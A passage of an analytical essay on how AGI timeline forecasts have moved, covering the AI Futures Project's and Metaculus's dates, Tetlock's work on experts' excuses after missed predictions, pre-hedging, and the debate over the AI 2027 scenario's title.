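The earliest values are guesses about what Kokotajlo would have said. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of arrival by 2040, and the group wrote that this "maybe means something like 2070 median". A single probability doesn't determine a median. If we assumed a constant yearly chance, 30% in 22 years would give a median of about 2061, nine years earlier. The fall in the median from 2070 to 2027 also sounds more dramatic than the change in his probability of arrival by 2040. That probability rose to 40% in early 2020 and must have been well over 50% by the end of 2022, though nobody recorded that figure.

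Several entries are also for different events. In November 2020 Kokotajlo was forecasting the date of a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. In November 2023 he gave 2027 for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. The group treats a bare year as its midpoint, so Lifland's apparent move from "2035" to "January 2035" may not reflect a change in his forecast.

Both forecasters moved later in 2025, and the passing of time can explain only a little of that. Kokotajlo's median slipped by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Suppose he had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving in those nine months, which is generous. If nothing but time had changed his forecast, his new median would be the date by which he had originally given AGI a 55% chance of arriving. For that date to be December 2030, his original forecast would have had to give AGI only a 5% chance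 of arriving in the two and a half years after its median. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that 2027 was the most likely single year. Most of the slip must have come from evidence, other people's arguments or the new model, as the stated reasons suggest.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates, citing new measurements by METR and newly tested models. The passing of time can't have contributed to this move. Kokotajlo had thought that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months, and he changed this to 4 months. He also cut the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

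On a plain exponential trend, cutting the required task length to a third saves log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At 4 months per doubling, that accounts for a little over six of the roughly eighteen months by which his date for an automated coder moved. (The saving would be smaller in the group's own forecasting model, where doublings may speed up.) So perhaps a third of the move came from his impression of one AI model, which outsiders can't check as they can METR's figures. The impression may have been right, since Lifland and Kokotajlo were never sure what task length an automated coder would require.

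Lifland's medians moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been 1 in 16. The passage of time should have pushed them slightly later, which makes the run a little more surprising. This is weak evidence that he was updating too slowly, and that in 2022 he could have predicted which way he would move next. The evidence is weak because a coherent forecaster may make many small moves in one direction and, rarely, a large one in the other, and because all five moves reflect the same rapid progress in AI.

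The two series are also not independent evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, share a model and react to the same measurements, so their dates have moved later and earlier at almost the same times. Their medians were four years apart in January 2026, and the April update moved both by a similar amount without bringing them closer. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland guessed that, apart from the numbers they put into the model, their largest remaining difference over the automated coder came from "vibes". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents pointed to 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt that it would take longer.

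### The August break

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become slightly earlier again, but it also redefined them to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The group admitted that it hadn't thought much about this before, and that some of its forecasters had already been assuming it. Dates that ignore possible slowdowns should be earlier than dates that allow for them, so part of the August change may come from the new assumption. If governments do slow AI down, the new forecasts will also be very hard to score.

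The same update shows how a date can depend on a trend more than on the calendar. In its simplest method, the group starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put this at 2 times, thought that the excess over 1 was doubling every 5 months, and judged that an automated coder would correspond to about 20 times. Going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, so

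4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months,

or about May 2028. If the trend holds exactly, this date won't move at all, however many months pass without an automated coder. If the doubling time is really 3.5 months, a figure that the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is about November 2027.

The group tried two other methods, based on revenue and on METR's task lengths, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement deserves some weight, but the forecasters chose the inputs themselves. They tried not to look at the results first, though Lifland had seen the simple version's results before he set his own inputs. They conceded that they might have been subconsciously confirming what they already believed.

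Two other statements from the second half of 2026 give dates for different milestones. In an interview recorded in late July and published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research and development. In November the group wrote in its latest update that a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. The two milestones are close enough to suggest that the dates have moved earlier, but neither date belongs in the column for AGI.

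A record of medians can show that forecasters moved their dates both earlier and later, and roughly when, but not whether they moved them too much. When the April update appeared on LessWrong, a reader asked Kokotajlo and colleagues to show how their whole distributions had changed over time. Regularly reporting even one probability, such as that of AGI by the end of 2030, would let others apply the movement test once they had enough comparable series.

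### The dates on Metaculus

Metaculus's two questions about general AI have kept their names and conditions, so their dates aren't affected by a change of definition like the one in August. In 2020, Lifland's median on the site for "weakly general" AI was 2041. Metaculus's median for that question was 23 June 2028 in a copy of the site's question list from 20 June 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 11 November 2026 to March 2032. By 26 October the median was 3 September 2027.

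That date should have moved later as time passed without a qualifying system. In June the forecasters put 25% on dates before 11 November 2026. If nearly all of that period passed without a qualifying system, the new median should lie where the June curve reached about 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%. Linear interpolation between June 2028 and March 2032 puts that point around spring 2030. The forecasters' new median was more than two and a half years earlier, so they must have seen strong evidence in the meantime or come to read the conditions more generously. The calculation leaves out anyone who thought a qualifying system already existed and only needed to be demonstrated.

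The stricter question, the one with the model Ferrari, had a median of February 2033 in June, with the middle half running from March 2029 to June 2041. Little of the probability was on 2026, so a few quiet months should have made almost no difference. On 4 September, the day after OpenAI began releasing Astra, a reader of the AI Futures Project blog again reported a median of February 2033. By 26 October it had moved more than two years earlier, to 8 November 2030. We can't separate Astra's effect from that of other news using two readings seven weeks apart, though the timing makes Astra the obvious explanation.

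A crowd's median can also move when nobody changes their mind. About 1,700 people had forecast on the first question by June and about 1,900 on the second, over several years and with varying diligence. If people who expect AGI soon visit the site after a big launch while others stay away, the median date moves earlier. Metaculus's series can therefore show how the site's combined forecast responded to a year of news, but not whether any single forecaster was coherent.

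## Excuses and shifted deadlines after a miss

Arithmetic explains part of why a predicted date moves later. The forecaster has to give a reason for the rest, and one who has just missed a deadline can nearly always find one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such reasons from experts on politics and found that they repeatedly used the same few. AI forecasters and people who doubt that AGI is near use them too, and some of the reasons are good.

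### Political experts after a miss

Tetlock's study ran for almost twenty years, and he published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and collected more than 80,000 probabilities from them. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them.

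He also measured how far experts changed their minds. Before the event, they said how likely it was if their own view of the situation was right, how likely it was if the main rival view was right, and how much they trusted their own view. Bayes' rule then determines how far they should move. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her own view, which gives the event a 70% chance, while the rival view gives it 30%. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence should become

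(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%,

a fall of about 17 points. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many. Foxes moved about 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs 19%. At those rates, a fox in this position would lower her confidence by about 10 points and a hedgehog by about 3.

According to a summary of the book on the investment research site CXO Advisory, experts also tended to state probabilities as if their own view were certain to be right. The expert in the example would say 70%, although her own answers imply 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%.

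Many experts avoided revising their beliefs by arguing that they hadn't really been wrong. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that the August 1991 coup had nearly succeeded. Experts who had expected Canada to break up could point to the 1995 referendum, which Quebec's separatists lost by about one percentage point. Others said that only their timing was off, or that they had made "the right mistake", since underestimating the Soviet threat would have been worse than overestimating it. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) calls "it almost happened" and "it will happen eventually" classic defences of forecasters in trouble.

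These arguments have some merit, since the coup might well have succeeded, but experts used them selectively. Those whose predictions had come true were much less interested in how close they had come to being wrong.

### The same defences in AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon and Newell could say that only the timing was off, and they deserve some credit for expecting something that many people thought impossible. But a timing error has to be judged against the length of the forecast. A two-year delay is a small error in a 20-year forecast but a large one in a one-year forecast. In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human within about 20 months. If his later forecast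 for the end of 2027 is the same prediction, as Marcus thinks, the wait has more than doubled, to 44 months. A claim that something will happen eventually can't be proved wrong, because it has no deadline. The timing defence is sound when the forecaster can explain what he got wrong about the pace and has applied the correction to the new date.

Amodei's answer that AI was writing 90% of the code "on many teams" at Anthropic resembles the defence that "it almost happened". By Greenblatt's estimates, the prediction nearly came true only if throwaway scripts are counted. The defence is sound if the forecaster chose the measure beforehand and would also admit when a correct prediction had nearly failed.

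Forecasters of AI who miss an early date can say they made "the right mistake" because early dates deserve more attention than their probability suggests. In a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that if AI is coming very soon, governments have to act now, whereas if it comes later they will have other chances. This is a good reason to prepare for an early date, but not to call it likely. The defence therefore works only for forecasters who published their real probability alongside the warning. The commenter expected many people to come away believing that forecasters had confidently predicted early dates, and thought this would cause conflict later.

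Forecasters can also blame a miss on bad luck. Someone who gave an event a 70% chance can say that the other 30% happened, and it takes a long record, not a single forecast, to show otherwise. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on about 2,000 national security officials, whose statements were true just 58% of the time when they had given them a 90% chance. Bad luck could explain being wrong about one in ten of those statements, but the officials were wrong about four in ten. The arrival of AGI will never produce a record like that, so readers can only check whether the forecaster stated a probability in advance. On Greenblatt's reading, Amodei's prediction about code left a 35% chance of a miss, so Amodei could reasonably have blamed bad luck, but he didn't.

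### Twenty years away since 1965

In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Machines could not do this by 1985 and still can't. People often say that AI has been predicted to be twenty years away ever since.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. They used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). One explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during their career. They found no support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive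 just in time to save them from dying, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this conclusion to a misread spreadsheet. The column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction, for example by a model or by unexplained expert judgment. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by profession for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

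| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The cluster is clear among AGI researchers and futurists but much less clear among other AI researchers. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away, but this range is wider than the original one and the data are sparse.

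A third finding was that recent predictions resembled those that had already failed, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that the recent ones had the same flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI within ten years, one within twenty and one within thirty. By 2011, all three ten-year predictions have failed, as have two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of the total, because short predictions fail first. If the failures in the real database resemble the whole set, people must have changed how they predict.

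Forecasters before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away. This is more worrying, because it suggests that they weren't learning much from the years that had passed. But it is weak evidence too, since a forecaster who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, if it hasn't already, can consistently keep predicting the same wait.

Simon's optimism was typical of early public predictions but perhaps not of early researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the database with 65 predictions, has six from before 1980, and all six gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is 1.6% (0.5 to the sixth power). Yet when Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the early 1970s, their median was fifty years, though he seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty. People with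 exciting views are more likely to announce them, and AI Impacts estimates that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do. The database is also a small sample, since *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

People who collect predictions can leave out those made by sceptics. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that none would. AI Impacts (2015) noted that the database listed only Kurzweil's prediction. If a computer passes by then, anyone who uses the database to count failed predictions will miss Kapor's.

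### Sceptics who change the test

After a machine passes a test, a sceptic can avoid admitting a miss by deciding that the test never measured intelligence. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. In 1996, the year Deep Blue first won a game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't.

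Hofstadter's revision was reasonable because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. His guess had been wrong, and he openly said so. The Metaculus conditions that narrow systems turned out to meet were wrong guesses of the same kind. Changing the test becomes an evasion when a sceptic does it every time and never says what would count instead. Such a sceptic can dismiss any result by saying that a machine passed the test, so it didn't require intelligence, just as a forecaster can excuse any miss by saying "it will happen eventually".

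Forrester's accusation that Marcus changed his criteria is harder to judge. The ten requirements Marcus cited against Astra come from a bet he made at the end of 2024, so he didn't invent them in response to Astra. But he had also helped to develop a published definition of AGI, and someone with two standards can apply whichever one the latest system fails. Marcus could avoid this suspicion by saying now which standard a system would have to meet to change his mind. ARC Prize has a better defence for denying that Astra's score proved AGI, because it had said from the start that even a perfect score wouldn't.

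Some sceptics never name a test. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer following rules understands nothing, however well it converses. Armstrong and Sotala note that some versions of this argument contain no verifiable prediction, because even an AI that behaved exactly like a human wouldn't count against them. Since Searle named no test, he can't be accused of shifting his criteria, but he also shouldn't get credit for a successful forecast when AI disappoints. Armstrong and Sotala suggest extracting predictions from such arguments where possible, even if the people who made them might object. For example, someone persuaded by Searle should expect an AI based on a modified human brain to seem conscious more readily than one built from other algorithms. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the same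 tools to optimists and critics, including the founders of the field at Dartmouth and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

People who expect AI soon are tempted instead to lower the standard. A reader of jessicata's list, *2025 in AI predictions*, argued that Anthropic's forecast doesn't imply AI will make Nobel-level discoveries, which take years, but only that AI could do tasks that take a laureate hours, days or perhaps weeks. That reading is plausible, because Anthropic's own description mentions tasks lasting days or weeks. The reader also made the argument before the deadline, and it should carry less weight from anyone who first thinks of it in July 2027.

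### A review date of 2028

Valentine, who joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, predicted in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) that when the early dates for AGI passed, people would admit that timelines had turned out a little longer but insist that AGI was still imminent. He compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever while it repeats. He proposed that if the situation in 2028 "feels basically like it does today", people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He called this a collective stop-loss order, after an investor's advance instruction to sell if a price falls too far.

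Valentine suspected that some of the alarm about AI came from unrelated emotional distress, though he accepted that this might be hard to disprove. He also foresaw that if the AI 2027 scenario failed to come true, people could excuse the miss by saying that its publicity had changed the outcome, and carry on as before.

Kokotajlo's record partly supports the worry. In December 2022 his median for AGI was about 4.5 years away, and in January 2026 it was about 4.9 years away, so his expected wait had not shortened in three years. Over a longer period it shrank, from about 7.9 years in August 2021 to about 3.2 in April 2026.

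*When Prophecy Fails*, a famous book from 1956, is now poor evidence for how AI forecasters will behave, though it might seem to support Valentine. In it, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter claimed that a small group who expected a great flood in December 1954 believed more strongly when it didn't come, and began recruiting. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to argue that the group had recruited beforehand and soon gave up its beliefs, and that the psychologists knew this. Studies of other failed prophecies had generally not reproduced the effect. One non-specialist, in an online discussion of the same title, thought Kelly might be overstating the contrast.

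The first reply to Valentine was that 2028 is too early for a review. A commenter said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and that a 2028 review made no sense for about 80% of registered predictions. Someone who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2028 also gave it a 90% chance of not arriving by then. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favors a rival who was certain it wouldn't by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. The date does matter for a few forecasters. An AI 2027 co-author wrote in the same discussion that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, and that he now gave 50% by the end of 2028. If that year ends without AGI, the evidence could favor such a rival over him by 2 to 1.

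Another commenter pointed out that outsiders had mostly heard the early dates, because those got elaborate websites and videos. If 2028 is uneventful, people who were worried because of that publicity should reconsider, whatever the specialists' median forecasts were. Valentine said he hadn't known that so many forecasts were later.

A second objection was that a later date doesn't make AI less dangerous. If AI in 2028 looks much as it did in 2025, we learn something about when superintelligence will arrive but very little about what it will do. The commenter who made this point listed observations that would be reassuring, such as slower algorithmic progress despite widespread use of AI for coding, or a first superintelligence that needs so much computing power that only a few copies can run.

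Valentine replied to a similar argument that he was instead asking what people would observe if distress was driving the alarm. His best suggestion was that AGI would keep turning out to be further away than the consensus said, though he thought this test would be slow and noisy. The result so far is mixed, since in 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier.

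Other commenters proposed different dates. One expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by around 2030 if transformative AI hadn't arrived. He thought algorithmic progress would then slow too, because most of it depends on having more computing power for experiments. He therefore considered 2032 or 2034 a more sensible time for a review, though he doubted that a single date was very useful when people should be substantially revising their forecasts throughout. Another thought the signs might be visible by 2027 or 2028, if companies didn't seem determined to start building five-gigawatt training systems.

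Valentine disliked the idea of waiting a decade, because people who are avoiding a question will readily agree to face it in ten years. He has a point, but 2028 is the wrong date for someone who never expected much by then. It would be fairer to give each forecaster their own date, such as the year by which they had given the event an 80% chance. If the event hadn't happened by then, that would be evidence of up to 5 to 1 against their forecast. Ana's date would be year 13.5, which shows how long a forecaster with a long tail can put off a serious review.

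Whatever the deadline, the condition that triggers the review needs a more precise definition. Valentine set a deadline and said what people should do afterwards, but he admitted that he couldn't precisely define his condition, "basically like it does today". Kwa estimates that AI had multiplied research output at Anthropic by about 2.5 by mid-2026, and OpenAI's president now talks about an AGI era. People who want to ignore the review can cite such changes and say that too much has already changed for it to apply.

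### Telling a revision from an evasion

A new date is easier to trust if the forecaster stated the old one clearly and said how it turned out, as Hofstadter did in one sentence. Otherwise the new forecast replaces the old one, and the miss doesn't count against the forecaster.

A forecaster who moves a date should also give a reason that is specific enough for others to check and sufficient to explain the size of the change. "Progress was slower than expected" is not enough, because it only restates the miss. When Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, he cited corrections to a model and evidence that AI had slowed programmers down.

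The most useful question is whether the opposite evidence would have moved the date the other way. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance and thinks there is a 40% chance that this year's models will be impressive. They disappoint him, and he lowers his forecast to 40%. For his original 50% to be consistent, impressive models would have had to raise it to x, where

0.4x + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.50, so x = 65%.

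If the forecaster says that impressive models would have left his probability at 50%, he should have started at 44%. If he says that disappointing models aren't evidence about the date, he can't treat impressive ones as a reason for an earlier date.

Forecasters rarely say in advance what would change their forecasts, so readers have to check whether they have moved their dates both earlier and later. Kokotajlo moved his later when events fell behind his scenario and earlier when coding progressed faster than he expected. One person who replied to Valentine had predicted in 2004–2007 that superintelligence would arrive between 2035 and 2045. By 2018 he had moved away from those dates, largely because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, and he returned to them when it did. He also said he would update heavily against superintelligence if progress was still stalled in 2035.

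That last commitment meets the remaining test because it sets a date for the next check, though 2035 is a long time to wait. A forecaster who hasn't set a date can choose when to check, and will probably do so when the evidence favors the forecast.

| Case | Old forecast stated and scored? | Named reason? | Has opposite evidence counted? | Next check fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei on 90% of code | stated, then claimed as true | narrowed the claim when questioned | not shown | no |
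| Kokotajlo on AGI, 2025–26 | medians published, with a history of changes | usually | yes, in both directions | regular updates, but no fixed test |
| Hofstadter on chess | stated as a guess, admitted wrong | yes | not shown | no |
| Marcus on AGI | two written standards | yes, requirements that Astra doesn't meet | not shown | the deadline of his bet |

Nobody in the table passes every test, and failing one doesn't prove bad faith. Lifland's moves to 2038 and 2035 may have been justified, but he has mostly forgotten his reasons, so nobody can now check.

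## Hedging in advance and the forecaster's reputation

A forecaster can also pre-hedge, which means adding a caveat before the deadline that will protect her reputation if the prediction fails. (In finance, the word has an unrelated meaning and refers to a dealer trading ahead of an expected client order.) Honest uncertainty can look the same, since an honest forecaster also says beforehand that she may be wrong. To tell them apart, we have to ask how much credit she loses for the caveat if the event does happen.

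Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027. If she publishes 30%, her Brier score will be 0.49 if it arrives and 0.09 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.21. Suppose instead that she writes a headline that implies a 90% chance and a footnote that implies a 10% chance, and afterwards points to whichever was closer. Her score is then 0.01 in either case, even if she knows nothing about AI.

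A fair hedge therefore has to pass four tests:

- It is as visible as the claim, so that people who remember one remember the other.
- It carries a number.
- It costs the forecaster credit if the event does occur.
- The forecaster made it before seeing the evidence that makes it useful.

Forecasters protect themselves in several ways, and each can be fair or unfair.

| Protection | Example | How a forecaster can abuse it |
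|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | a probability for every year | quoting only the part that fits the outcome |
| Caveat less visible than the headline | a year in the title, a later median in a footnote | citing the title after a hit and the footnote after a miss |
| Condition | "if nobody slows AI down" | deciding afterwards that somebody did |
| Claim that the warning may prevent the event | "this will happen unless governments act" | counting every miss as a success |

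### The title of AI 2027 and its first footnote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. It calls the story a "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. It says that "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" would make it possible to judge years later who had been right. Its first footnote discloses that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028.

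Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the story to make it more readable, was more open about this in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, so he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI 2027* could think of at most one person associated with the project who expected things to go that fast.

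Alexander's phrase can be scored, because putting the story at the 80th percentile of speed implies about a 20% chance that AI will move at least that fast. Someone who believed that should get a Brier score of 0.64 if the story comes true on time and 0.04 if it doesn't. If it comes true in 2027, they would still deserve credit for giving it 20 times the probability that a sceptic who said 1% did. But readers who remember only the title would credit them as if they had been certain. Kokotajlo's own probability was higher than 20%, since 2027 was his most likely year.

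Kokotajlo later explained that they had set the story in 2027 because that was his median when they began. When his median moved later, they considered moving the story, but kept the date because rewriting would have taken a lot of time without changing the story's implications. Alexander wrote more bluntly in his post that the date "would be annoying to change". One co-author added that the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say works better than design by committee.

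These are decent reasons for leaving the story alone, but they don't explain the title. If the implications were the same for 2028, the title didn't need a year. The team had chosen the title with the help of a survey. Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like", but others persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27". In hindsight, he thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" was the only one of his choices that would have been better.

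The same co-author defended using the most likely year for a scenario, provided it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster is open about it. A story has to happen at some date, and the most likely one is a natural choice. It doesn't follow that a story made entirely of likely events is itself typical. Lifland gave an example in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview. If there is a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening, the best guess for any single month is that nothing strange happens. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, however, the chance of at least one such event is

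1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 63%.

A writer who always picks the most likely event will produce a future that is too normal. The team tried to avoid this by including some unlikely details, so a wrong detail counts less against them than a wrong date.

AI 2027 also has two endings. In one the leading company keeps racing, and in the other it slows down. Lifland said the authors had worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. But the story forks only after the AI has begun to speed up its own development in 2027, so the second ending hedges against being wrong about the outcome but not about the year.

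### The reports of a "delay"

In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which carried the Guardian's text, began by saying that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Further down, it described 2027 as a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called the most likely year a "deadline", though nobody on the team had set one.

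The AI Futures Project replied that its forecasters had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Besides the mix-up of mode and median, it pointed out that several newspapers had mistakenly attributed to Kokotajlo dates on the group's website that were calculated from Lifland's settings. The group admitted that comparing the mode and median was "tricky" because it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently.

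The footnote was honest and early, but it wasn't visible enough. A more prominent caveat later didn't help much either. *AI 2027* added a note about its authors' mode and medians to its front page on 22 November 2025, and the reports of a delay appeared about six weeks later. Lifland told AXRP that a label right next to the graphs had identified the settings as his, and journalists had missed that too. The group then changed the graphs to show Kokotajlo's numbers by default, which is a better fix than a clearer label because it changes what people see first.

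In 2025, a commenter on LessWrong had already warned Kokotajlo that when people finally noticed the later dates, they would think the team was changing its predictions to fit the evidence. The commenter recommended renaming the scenario, perhaps to "If AI was 2027". Kokotajlo shared the worry, but thought renaming it had significant drawbacks as a way to draw attention to something the team had been saying since the beginning.

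### What the title cost

One critic, whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project, wrote on LessWrong that the title sacrificed credibility "come 2027" for short-term gains. He also thought more cooperative people would bear the consequences. The second charge is more serious because, if 2027 passes quietly, the public may stop listening to everyone who warns about AI, including forecasters who never gave an early date. Those forecasters would share the blame even though the team would have had most of the attention.

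The critic hadn't objected before publication, and Kokotajlo was fairly confident that the team would have chosen another title if he had. Another commenter argued that the critic, who claimed only to have said that he didn't know when dangerous AI would come, had attacked people who expected it around 2050 much harder than people who expected it very soon. The commenter inferred from this that the critic's own median was 2028 to 2030. Inferring a date from someone's choice of targets is unreliable, but the complaint has some force, because a forecaster who never states a number can't lose credit for getting it wrong.

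Lifland made the clearest concession, in reply to a blogger who feared that the field would look as foolish in 2028 as believers in the 2012 apocalypse did in 2013. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern and wrote that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at launch, or taken the time to move the story to a later date. The blogger answered that more disclaimers wouldn't have helped, because the research supplements and precise figures made the work look much more reliable than the team thought it was. Lifland accepted that the forecasts involved a lot of guesswork, but thought they were still among the best available.

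The main defence of the title is that an early date can deserve attention even when it is unlikely. One commenter argued that people with a public platform should warn of a serious risk that could arrive much sooner than most people expect, even if it probably won't. Oliver Habryka, who had some influence on the project, argued that people who believe in an early date should say so loudly, partly so that others can correct them when it fails. His argument applies better to a forecaster who expects the early date than to a team whose medians were later. In the interview, Lifland said he thought many readers had rightly moved towards taking an early arrival seriously, although more had fixed on the exact year than the team anticipated.

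Another commenter thought the year in the title would hardly matter. If AI looks far from normal by the end of 2027, he argued, nobody will blame the authors for the title, and if it looks normal, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. He may be right about public opinion, but two years make a difference when scoring the forecast, and an AI that seems extraordinary in 2027 would not make the title correct.

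### What rewards exaggeration

The economics paper *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses two situations that can lead forecasters to publish something other than their real beliefs, in opposite directions. In the first, forecasters compete for a prize for the most accurate forecast. In the second, an audience tries to judge how well informed each forecaster is by comparing the forecast with the outcome.

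Contests reward exaggeration because a forecaster who agrees with everyone else must share the prize. Suppose nine forecasters have named 2030 as the year of AGI, and a tenth thinks 2030 has a 20% chance and 2027 a 10% chance. Whoever names the right year wins, and ties split the prize. Her expected share is 2% (0.20/10) if she names 2030 and 10% if she names 2027, so she does better by naming the year she considers half as likely. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, contestants exaggerate by giving too much weight to their private information, which spreads the forecasts too widely.

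Concern for reputation can pull a forecast toward the consensus. Suppose the consensus date is 2035 and a forecaster's own evidence points to 2029. She trusts the two equally, so her honest forecast is 2032. If the audience takes that forecast at face value, it will infer that her evidence pointed to 2029. But she expects the event around 2032, so she would look better informed if the audience thought her evidence pointed there. Evidence for 2032, averaged with the consensus, gives 2033.5, so she is tempted to publish that date instead. A sensible audience will expect such shading and trust forecasts less, which makes it harder for her to convey what she knows, even when she reports honestly.

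AI forecasters face both pressures. A striking early date can win a large audience, while a forecaster whose colleagues predict similar dates may not want to give a very different one. Striking forecasts can spread even if nobody exaggerates on purpose, because readers choose which forecasts to pass on. One of the AI 2027 authors said that catchiness wasn't an explicit consideration in choosing the year. But several people had already published scenarios of this kind, and the one with a near date in its title became famous. We can't tell how much of its success came from the date, since it was also unusually detailed and well written.

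Experiments suggest that forecasters can express uncertainty and still be taken seriously. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, had people forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. An adviser can therefore state a probability of 20% confidently without pretending to be certain of the outcome.

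Stating a probability may also reduce the damage from false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had volunteers decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very frequent or very rare, and slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. When the forecast included a probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. These volunteers could compare many warnings with the weather that followed, whereas the public will see only a few early dates for AGI pass. The evidence still favours giving a probability with the year from the start.

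### Forecasts that come with a condition

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has given its forecast dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group announced this condition before any of the new dates had passed, and considered it more informative than guessing how much governments might slow AI down. The condition can still be used to excuse a missed date if nobody decides in advance what would show that it hadn't been met.

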